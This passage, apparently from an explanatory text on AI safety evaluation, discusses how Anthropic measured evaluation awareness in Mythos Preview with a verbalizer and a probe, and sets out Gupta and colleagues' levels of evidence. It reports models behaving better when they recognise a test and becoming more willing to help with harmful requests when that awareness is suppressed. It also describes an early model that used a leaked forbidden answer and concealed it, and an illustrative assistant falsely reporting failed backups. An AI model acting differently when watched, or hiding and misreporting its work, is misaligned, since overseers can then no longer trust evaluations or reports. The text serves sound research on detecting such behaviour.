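Anthropic used two tools to look for evaluation awareness in Mythos Preview. The researchers took conversations from automated safety tests and removed those that openly mentioned testing. They then applied the verbalizer just before each of the model's replies, and a grader decided whether the verbalizer's description referred to a test.

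| Result | Share of the model's turns |
|---|---|
| No sign of evaluation awareness | 83.0% |
| Ambiguous | 9.4% |
| Evaluation awareness, usually not stated in the text | 7.6% |

The ambiguous group is larger than the positive one, so even if every clear judgement is right, the true rate could be anywhere from 7.6% to 17.0%. The comparison with real use is more informative than either figure. Among about 2,700 turns from Anthropic employees' coding sessions, the verbalizer indicated evaluation awareness in only seven, or 0.3%. Anthropic cautions that the false alarm rate might be higher in higher-stakes real conversations, which would resemble the safety tests more closely.

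The other tool was a probe, built from pairs of prompts that described the same situation with and without a statement that it was a test. Its scores were noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results, which is poor convergent evidence in Campbell and Fiske's terms. One of the tools may be bad, or they may measure different things, since a prompt that announces a test is quite unlike a scene that only seems artificial.

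Anthropic is more confident about conversations that both the verbalizer and the probe flagged, and describes four of them. In one, the model refuses to help buy enriched uranium on an imaginary black market, and the verbalizer's output mentions a safety evaluation although the model's reasoning treats the danger as real. The probe flagged turns that scored in the top 5%, so if the two tools were unrelated, it would still flag about 5% of the turns that the verbalizer flagged. A few striking examples therefore don't establish agreement, which would require an overlap clearly above 5%.

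Nobody can check these measurements against what the model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested whether the verbalizer's results for Opus 4.6 change when the model's belief ought to change. They looked at the verbalizer's descriptions at 50 positions in each conversation and counted the conversation as showing awareness if any description referred to a test. More than 5% of conversations showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned being tested. The rate was 4% on real coding sessions, where both flagged conversations were about designing evaluations. Steering the model towards or away from evaluation awareness raised or lowered the rate as expected. Rewriting the prompts to sound more realistic either lowered it or left it unchanged.

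These results are encouraging, but each has another possible explanation. The researchers added the steering vector at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads, so the descriptions might mention tests whether or not the model had come to believe anything. Realistic prompts also look less like exam questions, so a verbalizer that described only the prompt's style would also give different descriptions for them. This second explanation is less likely because the grader was designed not to count descriptions of format alone, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 examples.

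The measure is also hard to interpret as a rate. If the verbalizer wrongly mentioned a test in one description out of 1,000, checking 50 positions would flag nearly 5% of conversations. It can also undercount. In a blackmail scenario, the model's output contained statements that it was being tested more often than the verbalizer's descriptions indicated a test, and even descriptions of positions next to those statements didn't mention one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions.

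When Anthropic suppressed evaluation awareness in an early version of Mythos Preview, the model became moderately more willing to help with harmful requests, while control vectors had smaller effects or none. Deception increased only slightly. The model's good behaviour in tests may therefore have depended partly on recognising that it was being tested, more for some dispositions than for others.

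### Matching the claim to the evidence

Gupta and colleagues propose three levels of evidence for research on human-like misbehaviour in AI. The levels depend on what the researcher wants to claim, unlike Joshi and colleagues' levels, which depend on what the researcher observes or changes. The last column applies Gupta and colleagues' levels to the backup assistant, with invented results.

| Level | What the researcher has to show | Wording it supports |
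|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Under a stated set-up and method of judging, the behaviour occurs at a certain rate | "In our simulated company, the assistant reported 12% of failed backups as successful" |
| Functional | In realistic conditions, the behaviour reliably has a harmful effect across different prompts and users | "Employees who received these reports put off repairs" |
| Causal-mechanistic | A specific factor produces the behaviour, shown by interventions that also test other explanations | "The assistant stopped giving false reports when we removed the penalty for failures, but not when we removed the script" |

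The table doesn't include the claim that the assistant "lied to protect itself". Gupta and colleagues say that claims about intentions or internal mechanisms need causal-mechanistic evidence, and that researchers without it should make a weaker claim. The causal factor can be a condition in the prompt or a signal in training, as well as something inside the network, so an engineer with no access to activations can sometimes provide this evidence.

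Researchers don't have to establish the levels in order; they can show what causes a behaviour without first showing that it does harm. The levels also justify different actions. Behavioural evidence can be enough to start monitoring a model or to disclose a problem, while functional evidence strengthens the case for restricting the model's use. Gupta and colleagues reserve causal-mechanistic evidence for safety arguments that must still hold when conditions change.

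Critics might reply that waiting for strong evidence is dangerous when the possible harm is severe, and that companies have used calls for more research to delay regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels. Gupta and colleagues agree that people should sometimes act on uncertain evidence, but object to describing it as settled. Their position seems right for the backup assistant, because an operator can restrict its access today based on one unexplained false report, without first deciding that it is a deceiver.

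The session with the leaked answer supports the claim that an early version of Mythos Preview once used a forbidden answer and concealed it, but not an estimate of how often this happens. The features and the verbalizer make it reasonable to suspect that a representation of avoiding suspicion influenced the margin of error, but Anthropic doesn't report suppressing that representation to test whether the model would then have disclosed the leak.
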